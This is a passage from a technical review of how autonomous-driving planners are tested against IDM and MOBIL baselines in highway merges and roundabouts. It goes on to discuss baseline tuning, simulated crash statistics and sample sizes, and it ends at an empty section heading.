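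Suppose a main-road car is 40 m from the merge point and a merging car is 28 m from it, both travelling at 5 m/s. They would reach it in 8 and 5.6 seconds, a ratio of 0.7, so a main-road driver with c = 0.8 yields and one with c = 0.6 doesn't. If the cars are 4 m long, as in the study, the yielding driver has an 8 m gap to the imagined leader. With "normal" IDM values, the driver brakes at less than 0.6 m/s² until the gap is large enough. The new follower has then already made room, so the lane change itself causes no extra braking, which removes the obstacle in the derivation.

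In C-IDM, even a driver with c = 1 ignores a merging car that has stopped short of the merge point, because at its current speed the car's time to reach that point is infinite. A planner tested in C-IDM traffic therefore has to keep its car creeping forward to get other drivers to yield. Bouton and colleagues accept that the model may not match human behaviour precisely, but value it for the range of behaviours it produces.

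*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021) extends C-IDM to several merging cars, and *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) uses it to plan merges. In *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021), a driver who intends to yield uses IDM to follow the merging car at a set time gap, without a cooperation level.

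### Predicting that nobody will yield

Bouton and colleagues tested planners in C-IDM traffic moving at about 5 m/s, with 10 to 14 cars on a 150 m lane, so gaps averaged 7 to 11 m. These conditions are close to those in which MOBIL gets stuck. The drivers' cooperation levels were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each planner had 1,000 runs, with 50 seconds per run to get through the merge.

This study used IDM as one of the prediction models, not to drive the ego vehicle. A tree-search planner that assumed a cooperation level of c = 0 for every driver, in effect predicting ordinary IDM traffic, took longest to merge and ran out of time most often. The same planner with c = 1, which expected everyone to yield, merged fastest. Both versions, and a third that assumed c = 0.5, crashed in well over 1% of runs. When tree search was given every driver's true cooperation level, it never crashed but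 still often ran out of time, probably because it had only half a second to compute each decision.

The learned planners ran out of time much less often. One that received only positions and speeds crashed in 2% of runs, and one that also estimated each driver's cooperation level crashed in about 0.6%. This is good evidence that estimating cooperation helps, at least when drivers' behaviour has the simple structure the estimator assumes.

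When the researchers trained a planner in dense traffic from the start, it learned to stay still on the ramp, which avoids every collision. They had to start training in lighter traffic, where attempts to merge succeeded often enough to earn a reward.

### IDM with and without a merging rule

Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, ran the most direct test of what a merging rule adds to IDM. Two 250 m roads meet at a known point, and the ego vehicle may be on either. Their plain IDM baseline follows the car ahead on its own road, or drives at the speed limit if there is none, and ignores the other road. A second baseline adds one rule: if a car on the other road is at a similar distance from the merge point, follow that car as well. These are the results over 100 random scenarios:

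| Planner | Success (%) | Success with no penalty for any car (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IDM | 80 | 12 |
| IDM with the merging rule | 94 | 57 |
| Learned planner, first training stage only | 93 | 64 |
| Learned planner, trained without stages | 77 | 23 |
| Learned planner, full training | 100 | 95 |

The extra rule removed 14 of plain IDM's 20 failures. A study that used only plain IDM as its baseline could have reported a 20-point lead for the learned planner, even though a single hand-written rule would have closed most of that gap. IDM with the rule did about as well as the planner from its first training stage, in which the other cars never yielded to merging traffic.

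Full training has a clearer advantage in the second column, which shows how many runs ended without any car losing reward. A car loses reward if, for instance, it makes another car brake hard. Hu and colleagues explain that the IDM baselines rely on other cars to react. The merging rule also responds only to a car in front on the other road and ignores one alongside or slightly behind.

But the fully trained planner had an advantage in this test, because copies of its own policy drove the other cars, with varying cooperativeness. Its 100% result may not hold in other traffic.

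### A cautious rule that always works, slowly

*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues, 2023) used a more careful hand-written baseline. It merges only if the car behind on the main road is at least 2.5 seconds back and, at current speeds, at least 5.6 seconds from hitting the merging car. Otherwise it gives way, and it can reverse its decision partway through. The paper compared this baseline with a tree-search planner that had a learned model of how other drivers respond. The traffic followed a version of C-IDM in which aggressive drivers yield less. The tests had four to seven vehicles on the road and random errors in the measured positions.

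Across 100 scenarios, the hand-written rule never entered an unsafe state but took longest to merge. The learned-prediction planner also had no violations, and its merging times were close to those of an "omniscient" planner that had access to the future.

The rule's perfect safety record follows largely from its settings. The study counted a state as unsafe if the gap was below 1.3 seconds or the time to collision was below 3.3 seconds, and the rule required much larger margins. Both its thresholds were medians from simulated merges, so it would have rejected many merges that went well. At 20 m/s, its 2.5-second gap is about three times the gap MOBIL requires in front of a "normal" driver.

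Arbabi and colleagues also varied the thresholds. With low thresholds, almost half the runs made a main-road car brake hard. Higher thresholds reduced the hard braking but made the merging car give way more often. A single baseline represents only one such trade-off, so a new planner could beat it on time just by being less cautious. That explanation is less likely here because the learned-prediction planner had no violations.

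### Merges where IDM is only the traffic

Some studies use IDM to simulate the traffic but do not test an IDM planner. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* compares its planner with three other game-theoretic planners across 100 tests. The new planner had no collisions, while the others had 0, 1 and 6. The study measured traffic flow by the final speed of a main-road car, which was 9.1 m/s with the new planner and 7.9 to 8.8 m/s with the others.

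An IDM and MOBIL baseline would have been informative, because this merge may not have needed a game-theoretic planner. The five main-road cars start at 10 m/s, spaced 15 to 36 m apart, measured front to front. If they are 5 m long and have otherwise "normal" settings, a merging car at 10 m/s would pass MOBIL's safety test in three of the four gaps, so a car following a simple rule might have merged in every run.

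In one of the paper's examples, the merging car speeds up, and half a second later a main-road car accelerates to block the merge. Ordinary IDM has no input for a car on the ramp, so unless the study's version adds one, the main-road car may just have been closing the gap of about 31 m in front of it.

*CARGO* (2026), a method for training groups of automated cars to merge, still uses IDM and MOBIL for its human drivers, adding random errors of 5% to their acceleration and steering. It simulates a 520 m road with a 100 m merging section in a modified highway-env. At its "high" density, four or five cars start on the first 220 m of the main road and as many on the ramp, so the cars on each are on average 44 to 55 m apart. They start at 20 to 30 m/s. A steady stream of "normal" IDM cars at 25 m/s would be about as closely spaced, so this is flowing traffic, and success in it is weak evidence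 that a method can merge into a queue.

### Why declining to merge can score well

Hallgarten and colleagues built the interPlan benchmark from nuPlan. In its lane-change scenarios, the ego vehicle must reach another lane. The score is nuPlan's weighted average with one more term, the share of required lane changes completed. A scenario with an at-fault collision still scores zero. The surrounding cars are either conservative IDM agents, which brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, or assertive ones, which brake only once it has moved over completely.

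Over 30 scenarios, plain IDM scored 61 and PDM-Closed scored 62, though neither ever reached the goal lane. IDM with MOBIL reached it in 52% of runs, more often than any other planner in the main comparison, but averaged only 54 and avoided collisions in just 80% of runs. Some crashes happened because the steering controller swung from side to side. In others, a car behind did not brake as MOBIL had assumed it would.

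The ranking follows from how the score is calculated. If a clean merge earned 100, a crash zero and staying put 62, attempting a merge would raise the expected score only when the chance of success was above 62%. A planner built to maximise this score would therefore merge at a 30% risk of crashing but not at a 40% risk. No real driver would accept either risk, so a high score doesn't show good judgement about when to merge.

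Hagedorn and colleagues ran the same 30 scenarios in IDM traffic and then with SMART controlling the other cars. The first number in each cell is the score in IDM traffic and the second the score in SMART traffic:

| Planner | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 63 → 59 | 62 → 58 | 63 → 53 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| PlanTF | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
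| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |

In dense traffic with SMART cars, plain IDM scored highest of the 13 planners, although it cannot change lanes. CaRL's score dropped from 66 to 29. In one run, CaRL suddenly changed lanes inside a junction and hit another car. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners fail more gracefully, for example by not changing lanes, and they consider the densest scenes nearly impossible.

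Staying in the lane may well be the right decision in such a scene, but IDM would do so even if the next lane were empty, and its scores of about 60 at every density reflect that. CaRL's gains at low and medium density, by contrast, suggest that it can use the room that SMART cars make.

These differences come from only ten scenarios per density, so one crash in place of a 62-point run lowers the average by 6 points. Two or three such crashes would account for PDM-Closed's fall from 62 to 46. The planner probably faced harder traffic, because SMART cars can cut in and nuPlan's IDM cars never do.

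A merging study needs to report at least how often the car merged, how often it crashed and how long merging took, because a combined score can hide that a planner never attempts to merge.

### What a win over IDM and MOBIL shows

If a new planner merges more often than IDM with MOBIL, it doesn't necessarily make better decisions, because the baseline may not have been given a merging rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) changes its planner's reward for on-ramp merging so that completing the merge counts. This is sensible training, but standard IDM and MOBIL have no equivalent objective. If such a planner beat them, the difference could come from knowing that the lane ends, from being able to adjust its speed to reach a gap, or from judging other drivers better, which is the only one of the three that people usually mean by better decisions in traffic.

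Researchers can separate these by improving the baseline in steps, adding first the end of the ramp, then a rule for matching speed with a gap, and then a rule like the one Hu and colleagues added. Any lead that remains over the improved baseline is better evidence of judgement.

The comparison is weaker still in a slow queue. Below about 5.5 m/s, MOBIL can fail to merge because of how its safety test is calculated, so any planner that accepts smaller gaps, even a reckless one, will merge more often. In Bouton and colleagues' test, the tree search that assumed everyone would yield was the fastest, but it crashed too often to be usable.

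The simple baseline is still worth running because it takes little compute, other teams can reproduce it exactly if they have its settings, and its success rate indicates how hard the scenarios are. If it merges safely nine times out of ten, most of the scenarios need little negotiation. The comparison can also expose a weak learned planner, such as the one trained without stages, which scored 77% against plain IDM's 80%.

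Stronger planners are available for comparison in most settings. On interPlan, one is SPDM, which can change lanes. Hallgarten and colleagues also tested a hybrid in which a language model chooses among manoeuvres such as "merge left" and PDM-Closed does the driving. With the best of their language models, the hybrid reached the goal lane in 43% of runs, avoided collisions in 87% and had an average score of about 70. In C-IDM traffic, tree search that is given the drivers' true settings is a demanding baseline, and an omniscient planner shows roughly how much improvement is possible.

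For dense traffic, the most relevant alternatives are planners that act to find out whether another driver will yield. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows one in a ramp merge. After 0.6 seconds, the car accelerates briefly, the other driver yields, and the car merges in front. The planners that don't probe in this way merge behind. This single scenario was chosen to illustrate the behaviour, so it doesn't show how often probing helps. In Arbabi and colleagues' tests, a planner with no incentive to gather information did nearly as well as theirs.

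*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) combines probing with a learned traffic model. For each candidate movement of the ego vehicle, the planner uses a small version of SMART to generate several possible reactions from the surrounding cars, then weighs the expected cost and collision risk across them. This addresses two errors. A planner that predicts the other cars before choosing its own movement can find every path blocked and freeze, while one that assumes others will adapt to it can become too aggressive.

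Such planners can be slow. Arbabi and colleagues' program took about 200 milliseconds per round of tree search and used 150 rounds for each decision in their worked examples. Each decision therefore took about 30 seconds, but a merging car has to make one roughly every second.

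## Roundabouts: giving way without a car ahead

A car entering a roundabout has to give way to cars that are not in its lane. IDM responds only to the car ahead in its own lane, so it does not respond to those cars until their paths meet its own.

Suppose the ego vehicle is moving at 3 m/s and is 8 m from the conflict point, where its path joins the circle. With the "normal" IDM values and an empty lane ahead, it accelerates at about 1.4 m/s². A circulating car is 15 m from the same point and moving at a steady 8 m/s. The ego vehicle's time t to the conflict point solves 3t + 0.7t² = 8, which gives 1.86 seconds. The circulating car takes 15/8, or 1.88 seconds, so they arrive at almost the same time, and the ego vehicle is then moving at 5.6 m/s.

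The ego vehicle could stop in time to avoid this crash by braking gently, at under 0.6 m/s². Plain IDM makes it speed up instead, and if the circulating car also runs on plain IDM, neither car slows down.

### Rules for giving way

The simplest addition to IDM is again an imaginary stopped car, placed at the yield line. If the line is 2 m before the conflict point, the ego vehicle in the example is 6 m from the line. IDM then brakes at 1.9 m/s² and stops the vehicle about 2 m short of the line.

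A critical-gap rule can decide when to remove the imaginary car. It lets the ego vehicle go when the nearest circulating car is far enough away in time. In PTV Group's *Priority rule Example 1*, instructions for a traffic simulator, the default gap is at least 3 seconds and at least 5 m. The distance condition is needed for slow traffic, because a car moving at 1 m/s can be 4 seconds away and still leave no room to enter. In the opening example the circulating car is 1.9 seconds away, so the ego vehicle waits.

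A single threshold doesn't suit every start. Suppose the circulating car is 3 seconds away at 8 m/s and doesn't brake. If the ego vehicle is already rolling, as in the example, its full 5 m length passes the conflict point in 2.7 seconds, just before the other car arrives. If it starts from rest 4 m short of the point, it needs 3.6 seconds, and the circulating car hits it. MOBIL's safety criterion adapts better when a program applies it to the predicted moment of entry. With b_safe at 4 m/s² and a "normal" driver in the circulating car, it requires a gap of about 3.7 seconds for the rolling start and 4.6 seconds for the standing start.

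Virtual leaders produce smoother driving. The program copies a car from the circle onto the ego vehicle's path, at the same distance from the conflict point, and IDM follows the copy. If the ego vehicle is 20 m from the point at 5 m/s and a circulating car is 8 m from it at 8 m/s, the copy's rear bumper is 7 m ahead and moving away. IDM keeps accelerating at about 0.7 m/s², and the ego vehicle enters behind the circulating car without stopping. In the opening example, however, the circulating car is further from the conflict point than the ego vehicle, so its copy is placed behind the ego vehicle, where it has no effect on IDM's output. The program therefore also has to rank the cars by arrival time or right of way.

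The remaining option is a priority rule between predicted paths. The program predicts where each car will be over the next few seconds, looks for overlaps and makes the car with lower priority yield. The result depends on the forecast, which in the example assumes constant speed and has the ego vehicle reaching the conflict point 0.8 seconds after the circulating car. That gap may look safe, but the ego vehicle then accelerates and creates the conflict. A second check half a second later would put the arrivals only 0.3 seconds apart, while the ego vehicle still has enough room to stop.

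An automated car following any of these rules may wait for a car that is about to leave the roundabout. *How Do Drivers Behave at Roundabouts in a Mixed Traffic?* (2023) describes earlier work on predicting when a driver will exit, in which a map-based method did about as well as a data-based one.

Graf, Speidel and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles at Ulm University*, combined several of these ideas in a test car that drives through roundabouts in public traffic. Their planner uses the enhanced IDM to generate candidate trajectories, some of them behind a virtual leader. It then picks the one with the lowest cost:

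J = wₑjₑ + wₒ Σ P·jₒ

Here jₑ is the negative of the ego vehicle's average acceleration, and jₒ is how much another driver would have to change acceleration in response, which the planner estimates with IDM. The sum runs over the other vehicles and several predictions of what each will do, weighted by their probabilities P. The weights wₑ and wₒ set the balance between the ego vehicle's interests and those of other drivers, as MOBIL's politeness factor does. The drives show that IDM can get through real roundabouts once it can represent crossing traffic, but they can't establish how often it would fail.

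### Lanes and exits inside the circle

A roundabout with several lanes also requires lane changes. Tian and colleagues describe a two-lane example. For the first exit, a car can stay in the outer lane. For the second, it can use either lane. The inner lane is shorter, but the car then has to cross back in front of other cars. For the third, it has to move into the inner lane and then back to the outer one.

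MOBIL does not account for the exit on a roundabout, just as it does not on motorways. Programmers can use Kreidieh and colleagues' remedy, which is to place an imaginary stopped car in the inner lane, level with the exit. A "normal" driver travelling at 8 m/s, 40 m behind that car, gains about 1 m/s² by moving to the outer lane. This gain is far above the usual threshold, so programmers do not need to multiply the incentive as Kreidieh and colleagues did.

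A quarter of a circle with a 20 m radius is 31 m long, so a car travelling at 8 m/s covers it in less than four seconds, and the safety test may reject every gap in that time. The sensible response is then to go round again, which a motorway driver can't do. A benchmark that stops the run after a fixed time would probably count this as a failure.

### What highway-env's roundabout task does

Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.roundabout_env* defines the roundabout task in the simulator highway-env. The roundabout has four arms and two circular lanes, with radii of 20 and 24 m. The ego vehicle approaches from the south at 8 m/s on a route to the northern exit. It steers along the route automatically, so the planner only changes lanes and chooses a target speed of 0, 8 or 16 m/s. A run lasts 11 seconds. By default, four other cars drive using IDM and MOBIL, starting at about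 16 m/s.

That speed is not physically realistic. At 16 m/s, a car's sideways acceleration is 12.8 m/s² in the inner lane and 10.7 m/s² in the outer lane, but on a dry road its tyres slide above about 9 m/s². IDM has no input for the curve of the road, so Graf and colleagues lower the desired speed in bends.

The roundabout task has no rule that makes any car give way. It uses an ordinary road, although highway-env also has a "regulated road", described in Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.road.regulation*. Twice a second, the regulated road predicts every car's path at constant speed over about three seconds and, if two would overlap, sets the lower-priority car's target speed to zero. Switching to it would not be enough to make cars give way properly, because the task gives its lanes no priorities and the rule never makes the learning agent yield.

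A circulating IDM car therefore brakes for the ego vehicle only once both are in the same lane, and the car that enters from the east does not give way to any vehicle. *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving* (2022) uses a very similar roundabout and states that vehicles in the circle have right of way. In highway-env's default task, the ego vehicle can learn this rule only from collisions.

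According to Farama Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles*, cars detected others only on their own stretch of lane until version 1.12. Each lane of the circle consists of eight stretches, 15 to 20 m long, so a car could fail to detect another directly ahead of it in the next stretch. The original task, roundabout-v0, keeps this behaviour so that old results remain reproducible. Roundabout-v1 also searches connected stretches but, like roundabout-v0, has no give-way rule.

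Because of the starting positions, whether the ego vehicle avoids a collision in the first seconds depends partly on chance. It begins about 20 m from the circle and would arrive after roughly 2.4 seconds at 8 m/s. A car in the outer lane passes the same entry after about 2.0 seconds, so an ego vehicle that holds its speed may enter behind that car without deciding to yield. But the other car's speed varies randomly by about 2 m/s, which is enough to turn the near miss into a collision.

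The default reward differs little between waiting and getting through the roundabout. A crash subtracts 1, top speed adds 0.2 and a lane change subtracts 0.05, and the program rescales the total so that a crash scores 0 and driving at top speed scores 1. A stationary car then scores 1/1.2, or 0.83, at every step, and reaching the exit earns no reward.

Planners with similar average rewards can differ widely in how often they reach the exit. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios*, trained several planners on roundabout-v0 with more traffic and a similar reward. Soft actor-critic reached the exit in 60% of runs and a decision transformer in 94%, yet their average rewards were 20.7 and 20.9 out of a possible 22. The paper's new planner reached the exit in 98.75% of runs and crashed in the rest.

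Zhang and colleagues compared it only with other learned planners. They trained it on 5,400 runs by a tree-search planner but didn't report how well that planner scored. Without a hand-written baseline, it is hard to tell whether 98.75% reflects a good planner or an easy task. This kind of comparison is common in roundabout studies. *Safe, Efficient, Comfort, and Energy-saving Automated Driving through Roundabout* (2023) also compares learned planners only with each other, and it found just three earlier studies that used deep reinforcement learning at roundabouts.

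### Experiments with hand-written baselines

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts*, compared a tree-search planner with two game-theoretic planners, which are utility-based baselines. The simulated roundabout has two lanes and no signals. In one test, all four cars were automated. In the other, four simulated human drivers, controlled by IDM, joined them. These are the collision rates:

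| Planner | All cars automated | Half automated |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg game | 16% | 33% |
| Nash game | 11% | 29% |
| Tree search without adaptive risk checks | 13% | 17% |
| Full planner, shallower search | 4% | 5% |
| Full planner, deeper search | 0% | 2% |

Much of the full planner's advantage comes from its risk checks, which discard any branch of the search in which the estimated risk is too high, with a stricter limit near human drivers. When all the cars were automated, tree search without these checks crashed slightly more often than the Nash planner. In mixed traffic, the checks accounted for 15 points of the full planner's 27-point lead over the Nash planner. Every planner's average speed in mixed traffic was between 4.8 and 5.3 m/s, so the safer versions were not simply driving more slowly.

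The checks enforce a minimum safe distance, and reducing it from 2 m to 1 m raised the full planner's collision rate from 2% to 9%. Lin and colleagues do not report such settings for the game-theoretic planners, or the number of runs. They took the Stackelberg planner from *Decision Making of Connected Automated Vehicles at An Unsignalized Roundabout* (2021), which concerns connected cars that can share their intentions, but IDM drivers share no information.

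The experiment doesn't test an IDM planner with a yielding rule, but its full planner predicts human drivers using IDM plus random errors, which are larger in the outer lane. When Lin and colleagues removed the errors, collisions fell from 2% to zero, which they expected because the prediction then matches the simulator. With the same errors in both lanes, collisions rose to 11%, as the car hesitated and got stuck. The errors are meant for drivers who depart from IDM, so only a test with such drivers could show whether the errors help.

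*Multi-Vehicle Control in Roundabouts using Decentralized Game-Theoretic Planning* (Jamgochian, Menda and Kochenderfer, 2022) used IDM as a baseline. The experiments simulated a busy roundabout from INTERACTION, a collection of traffic recordings made by drone. Cars appeared at their recorded times and followed their recorded paths, while the method under test set every car's acceleration. The IDM baseline used the nearest car within 20° of straight ahead as each car's virtual leader.

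It did "surprisingly well" at first, with rare collisions when two merging cars did not detect each other. As more cars arrived, traffic slowed to a standstill. Collisions then increased sharply because new cars kept appearing where there was no space. The game-theoretic planner kept traffic moving safely but was too slow to run in real time.

The narrow cone explains the early collisions. If the two roads in the opening example met at a right angle, the circulating car would be 62° from straight ahead, so the ego vehicle would ignore it. The game-theoretic planner considered cars up to 120° to either side, within 20 m, so it also had more information. The standstill probably occurs because, with no right of way, two cars can each treat the other as the leader and both wait. Cars already in the circle need priority so that they can leave and make room. Jamgochian and colleagues acknowledge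 that extra rules might solve such problems but expect many awkward special cases.

A very cautious rule, by contrast, can wait too long. *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared a learned planner with a simple rule in three experiments of 3,000 runs each, with up to four, six or eight other cars. The rule rarely crashed, but it tended to enter only when the roundabout was empty, and the study counted running out of time as a separate failure. Almost any planner that accepts a reasonable gap would finish more runs than this rule. But learning alone did not guarantee good judgement, since one of the study's algorithms learned to enter whether or not the road was clear.

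Rules in full driving software can be both too cautious and too risky. *Navigating roundabouts and unprotected turns in autonomous driving* adds a yielding rule to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The rule uses mapped lanes and stop lines to select the relevant vehicles, predicts whether they would hit the car on its planned path, and determines whether to yield. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, from the same project, in 120 roundabout-entry runs with circulating traffic.

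The software crashed in eight of the 120 runs. Those eight began with a time to collision of 1.2 to 1.4 seconds, while all the others began with at least 1.95 seconds. In the crashes, the software reacted within 0.6 seconds but braked at an average of 2.6 to 3.0 m/s² when it needed 3.4 to 4.1 m/s². In 99 of the other 112 runs, it left so much time between the two cars passing through the same space that the test rated it "ultra-conservative". Raising its critical gap would have made those 99 runs even slower, and might not have prevented the crashes if the car was already committed to entering.

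### What recordings can supply

Recordings of real roundabouts could improve a baseline's settings, but following and giving way need separate fits. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Choi and Kim that calibrated a car-following model on recorded driving at a roundabout. Such a fit can set IDM's time gap and acceleration for a car following another in the circle, but it can't determine when a driver at the yield line will go, because that driver may have no car ahead.

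To model when drivers enter a roundabout, researchers need the gaps that drivers refused as well as the ones they took. If a driver refuses gaps of 2.1 and 3.4 seconds and then takes one of 5.0 seconds, their critical gap is probably between 3.4 and 5.0 seconds. If a driver takes the first gap, its length gives only an upper limit on their critical gap. Cautious drivers refuse more gaps, so counting every refusal equally makes the average driver look more cautious than they are.

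Drone recordings such as INTERACTION and rounD, a German roundabout dataset, suit this work because they show the waiting car and the circulating traffic together. Mcity's *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022) notes that most research on accepted gaps used older and less accurate sensors. It asks whether an automated car's minimum gap should be 2 or 5 seconds, and whether people would find a car that waits for 10 seconds too timid. The right minimum depends on the ego vehicle's speed, so a baseline should use gaps from drivers who approached in a similar way, without mixing rolling entries and standing starts.

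### Separating the yielding rule from the decision method

When a planner is reported to beat plain IDM at a roundabout, its entire advantage could come from the yielding rule. The effect of Lin and colleagues' risk checks suggests that the rule can also account for a large share of the advantage over stronger baselines.

The clearest test would run IDM and the new method on the same scenarios, each with and without the same yielding rule. If IDM with the rule comes close to the new method with it, the rule accounts for most of the new method's advantage over IDM alone. All four planners need the same information about nearby cars and right of way, and if one is given each car's exit, the others should be too.

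Evaluations should also vary the critical gap, for instance from 2 to 6 seconds, as Arbabi and colleagues varied their merging thresholds. A new method makes better decisions if it crashes less often than the IDM baseline at the same average wait. None of the roundabout studies above reports this comparison. In highway-env, running a car that holds a constant 8 m/s would also help measure how much the starting positions affect the results.

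## Tuning, sample size and what a simulated result says about safety

A new planner that crashes less often than IDM in simulation may still be no safer. IDM may have been poorly tuned, the difference may be due to chance, or the simulated crashes may have little to do with real ones. Researchers can guard against one of these problems and overlook the others.

### Fitting IDM to recorded driving

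Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, fitted IDM to three drivers. Each had driven a car with a forward radar along a one-lane road in Stuttgart in the afternoon rush hour, for between four and seven minutes. In the simulation, the car ahead moves as recorded, and IDM drives the follower from the recorded starting gap and speed. A search program then adjusts IDM's parameters to make the simulated gap s_sim match the recorded gap s_rec. One of their error measures is

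error = √⟨((s_sim − s_rec)/s_rec)²⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over time. Being 5 m out counts as 100% at a gap of 5 m but only 5% at a gap of 100 m. They matched gaps because a good match in gap also brings the speeds into line, whereas small speed errors can add up to a large error in the gap.

IDM's errors ranged from 11 to 29%, depending on the driver and the error measure. The table shows results for a measure that balances small and large gaps.

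| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap T (s) | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.30 |
| Maximum acceleration a (m/s²) | 1.23 | 0.98 | 1.56 |
| Comfortable deceleration b (m/s²) | 3.20 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Desired speed v₀ (km/h) | 252 | 252 | 58 |
| Error with own settings (%) | 21 | 26 | 13 |
| Error with the other two drivers' settings (%) | 29, 29 | 35, 40 | 41, 27 |

The desired speed of 252 km/h is the highest value the search allowed. Drivers 1 and 2 were in traffic throughout and never reached the speed they wanted, so their recordings set only a lower limit on that speed. A planner with these settings would accelerate toward 252 km/h on an empty city street.

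The comfortable deceleration b varies fivefold, partly because these recordings don't determine it precisely. The difference still affects the driving. When a car is travelling at 10 m/s and closing on the car ahead at 3 m/s, driver 1's settings add 8 m to the desired gap and driver 3's add 15 m.

Drivers also vary from one moment to the next. At three red lights, Driver 3 left gaps of 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 m, which no single value of s₀ can reproduce. Kesting and Treiber calculate a minimum error of 7.9% from these stops and conclude that such variation explains much of the total error. But the stops cover only about 15% of the recording. If the model fitted perfectly everywhere else, the error over the whole recording would be about 3%. The actual error on the same measure is 18%, so the stops don't show that such variation causes most of it.

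*Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) reports errors of 8.3 to 12.5% for IDM and a second model on American recordings, with neither model clearly better. It measured errors in speed, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from Stuttgart. Some recordings produced a negative time gap because the driver was speeding up while the gap shrank. The paper suggests these were failed attempts to change lanes, which a car-following model can't describe.

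### Giving the baseline a fair chance

Researchers should fit IDM to recorded driving when they use it to represent human drivers. When they use it as a baseline planner, it is compared with the new method by score, so they should tune it for that score, with about as much effort as they spend on the new method.

Small changes in the settings can decide a comparison. Consider again the steady stream of "normal" IDM cars that a 5 m car has to merge into, this time moving at 7 m/s. MOBIL's safety test gives these results:

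| b_safe (m/s²) | Traffic's time gap T (s) | Gap between cars (m) | Gap the new follower needs (m) | Room left (m) | Can a 5 m car merge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 | Never |
| 4 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 | Never |

A study could therefore report that MOBIL always merges or that it never does, with defensible settings in either case. Driver 1's time gap of 1.12 seconds would also leave too little room. In traffic with uneven gaps, the change would be more gradual but in the same direction.

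Tuning a new planner more than the baseline can make it look better even when the settings make no difference. Suppose both planners crash in 5% of runs whatever their settings. A team tries 20 settings for the new planner, tests each in 200 runs and reports the best. On average, the best setting will have a measured crash rate of about 2.4%. If the team tests the baseline once with its default settings, its measured rate will be about 5%, and the new planner will seem to halve the crash rate. To avoid this, researchers can tune both methods on one set of scenarios and report results from another.

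The baseline and the new method may also receive unequal information. For example, Hoel and colleagues gave their tree search the equations governing the surrounding cars. Researchers can check how much this matters by giving the baseline the same information or withholding it from the new method. Withholding it is often easier, since IDM cannot use most extra inputs.

### How many runs a difference needs

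Suppose the baseline crashes in 10 of 200 runs (5%) and the new planner in 8 of 200 (4%). If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.04 × 0.96/200) = 0.021

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 4 percentage points. The new planner could plausibly be 5 points better or 3 points worse. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 3,300 runs per planner.

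Running both planners on the same scenarios makes the comparison more precise, because some scenarios are hard for both. Suppose both planners crash in the same seven scenarios, the baseline alone crashes in three more and the new planner alone in one more. The margin of error falls to about 2 points, but the new planner's 1-point lead depends on only four scenarios. If each planner were equally likely to be the one that crashed in each of those four, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 1, in either direction, would occur 62% of the time.

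A simulation with no crashes also doesn't show that a planner's crash rate is zero. A planner with a true crash rate of 0.3% per run has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 independent runs without a crash (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Observing no crashes in 1,000 runs therefore rules out only crash rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With no crashes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

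That limit is far above the rate for human drivers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* gives 3.00 crashes per million miles for Michigan. By the same rule, a planner would need a million crash-free miles to show that its rate was no higher. The 1,118 runs of Val14 last 15 seconds each, so at an average of 10 m/s they cover about 100 miles.

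### Repeated runs and repeated training

Repeating a run adds information only if something changes. In log replay, a planner that makes no random choices does the same thing every time, so ten passes through 200 scenarios still give only 200 results. Even with some randomness, repeats of one scenario tend to resemble each other. In the same Michigan study, the driving software Autoware went through 36 cut-ins three times each without a crash. The upper limit on its crash rate in such cut-ins would be 2.7% if all 108 runs were independent, and 8% if the repeats added no information.

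Learned planners have another source of chance, the random seed that sets a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. Suppose a team trains the same planner from five seeds, tests each version in 200 runs and finds crash rates of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10%, an average of 5%. Treating the results as 1,000 independent runs gives a margin of about 1.4 points, but the spread between the five versions gives one of 3.9 points. The larger margin is right for a claim about the training method, though the smaller one would be closer to right for a claim about only these five networks. Comparing IDM, which has no training seed, with the best of the five would repeat the mistake of reporting only the best setting.

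### Scenarios chosen because a planner failed

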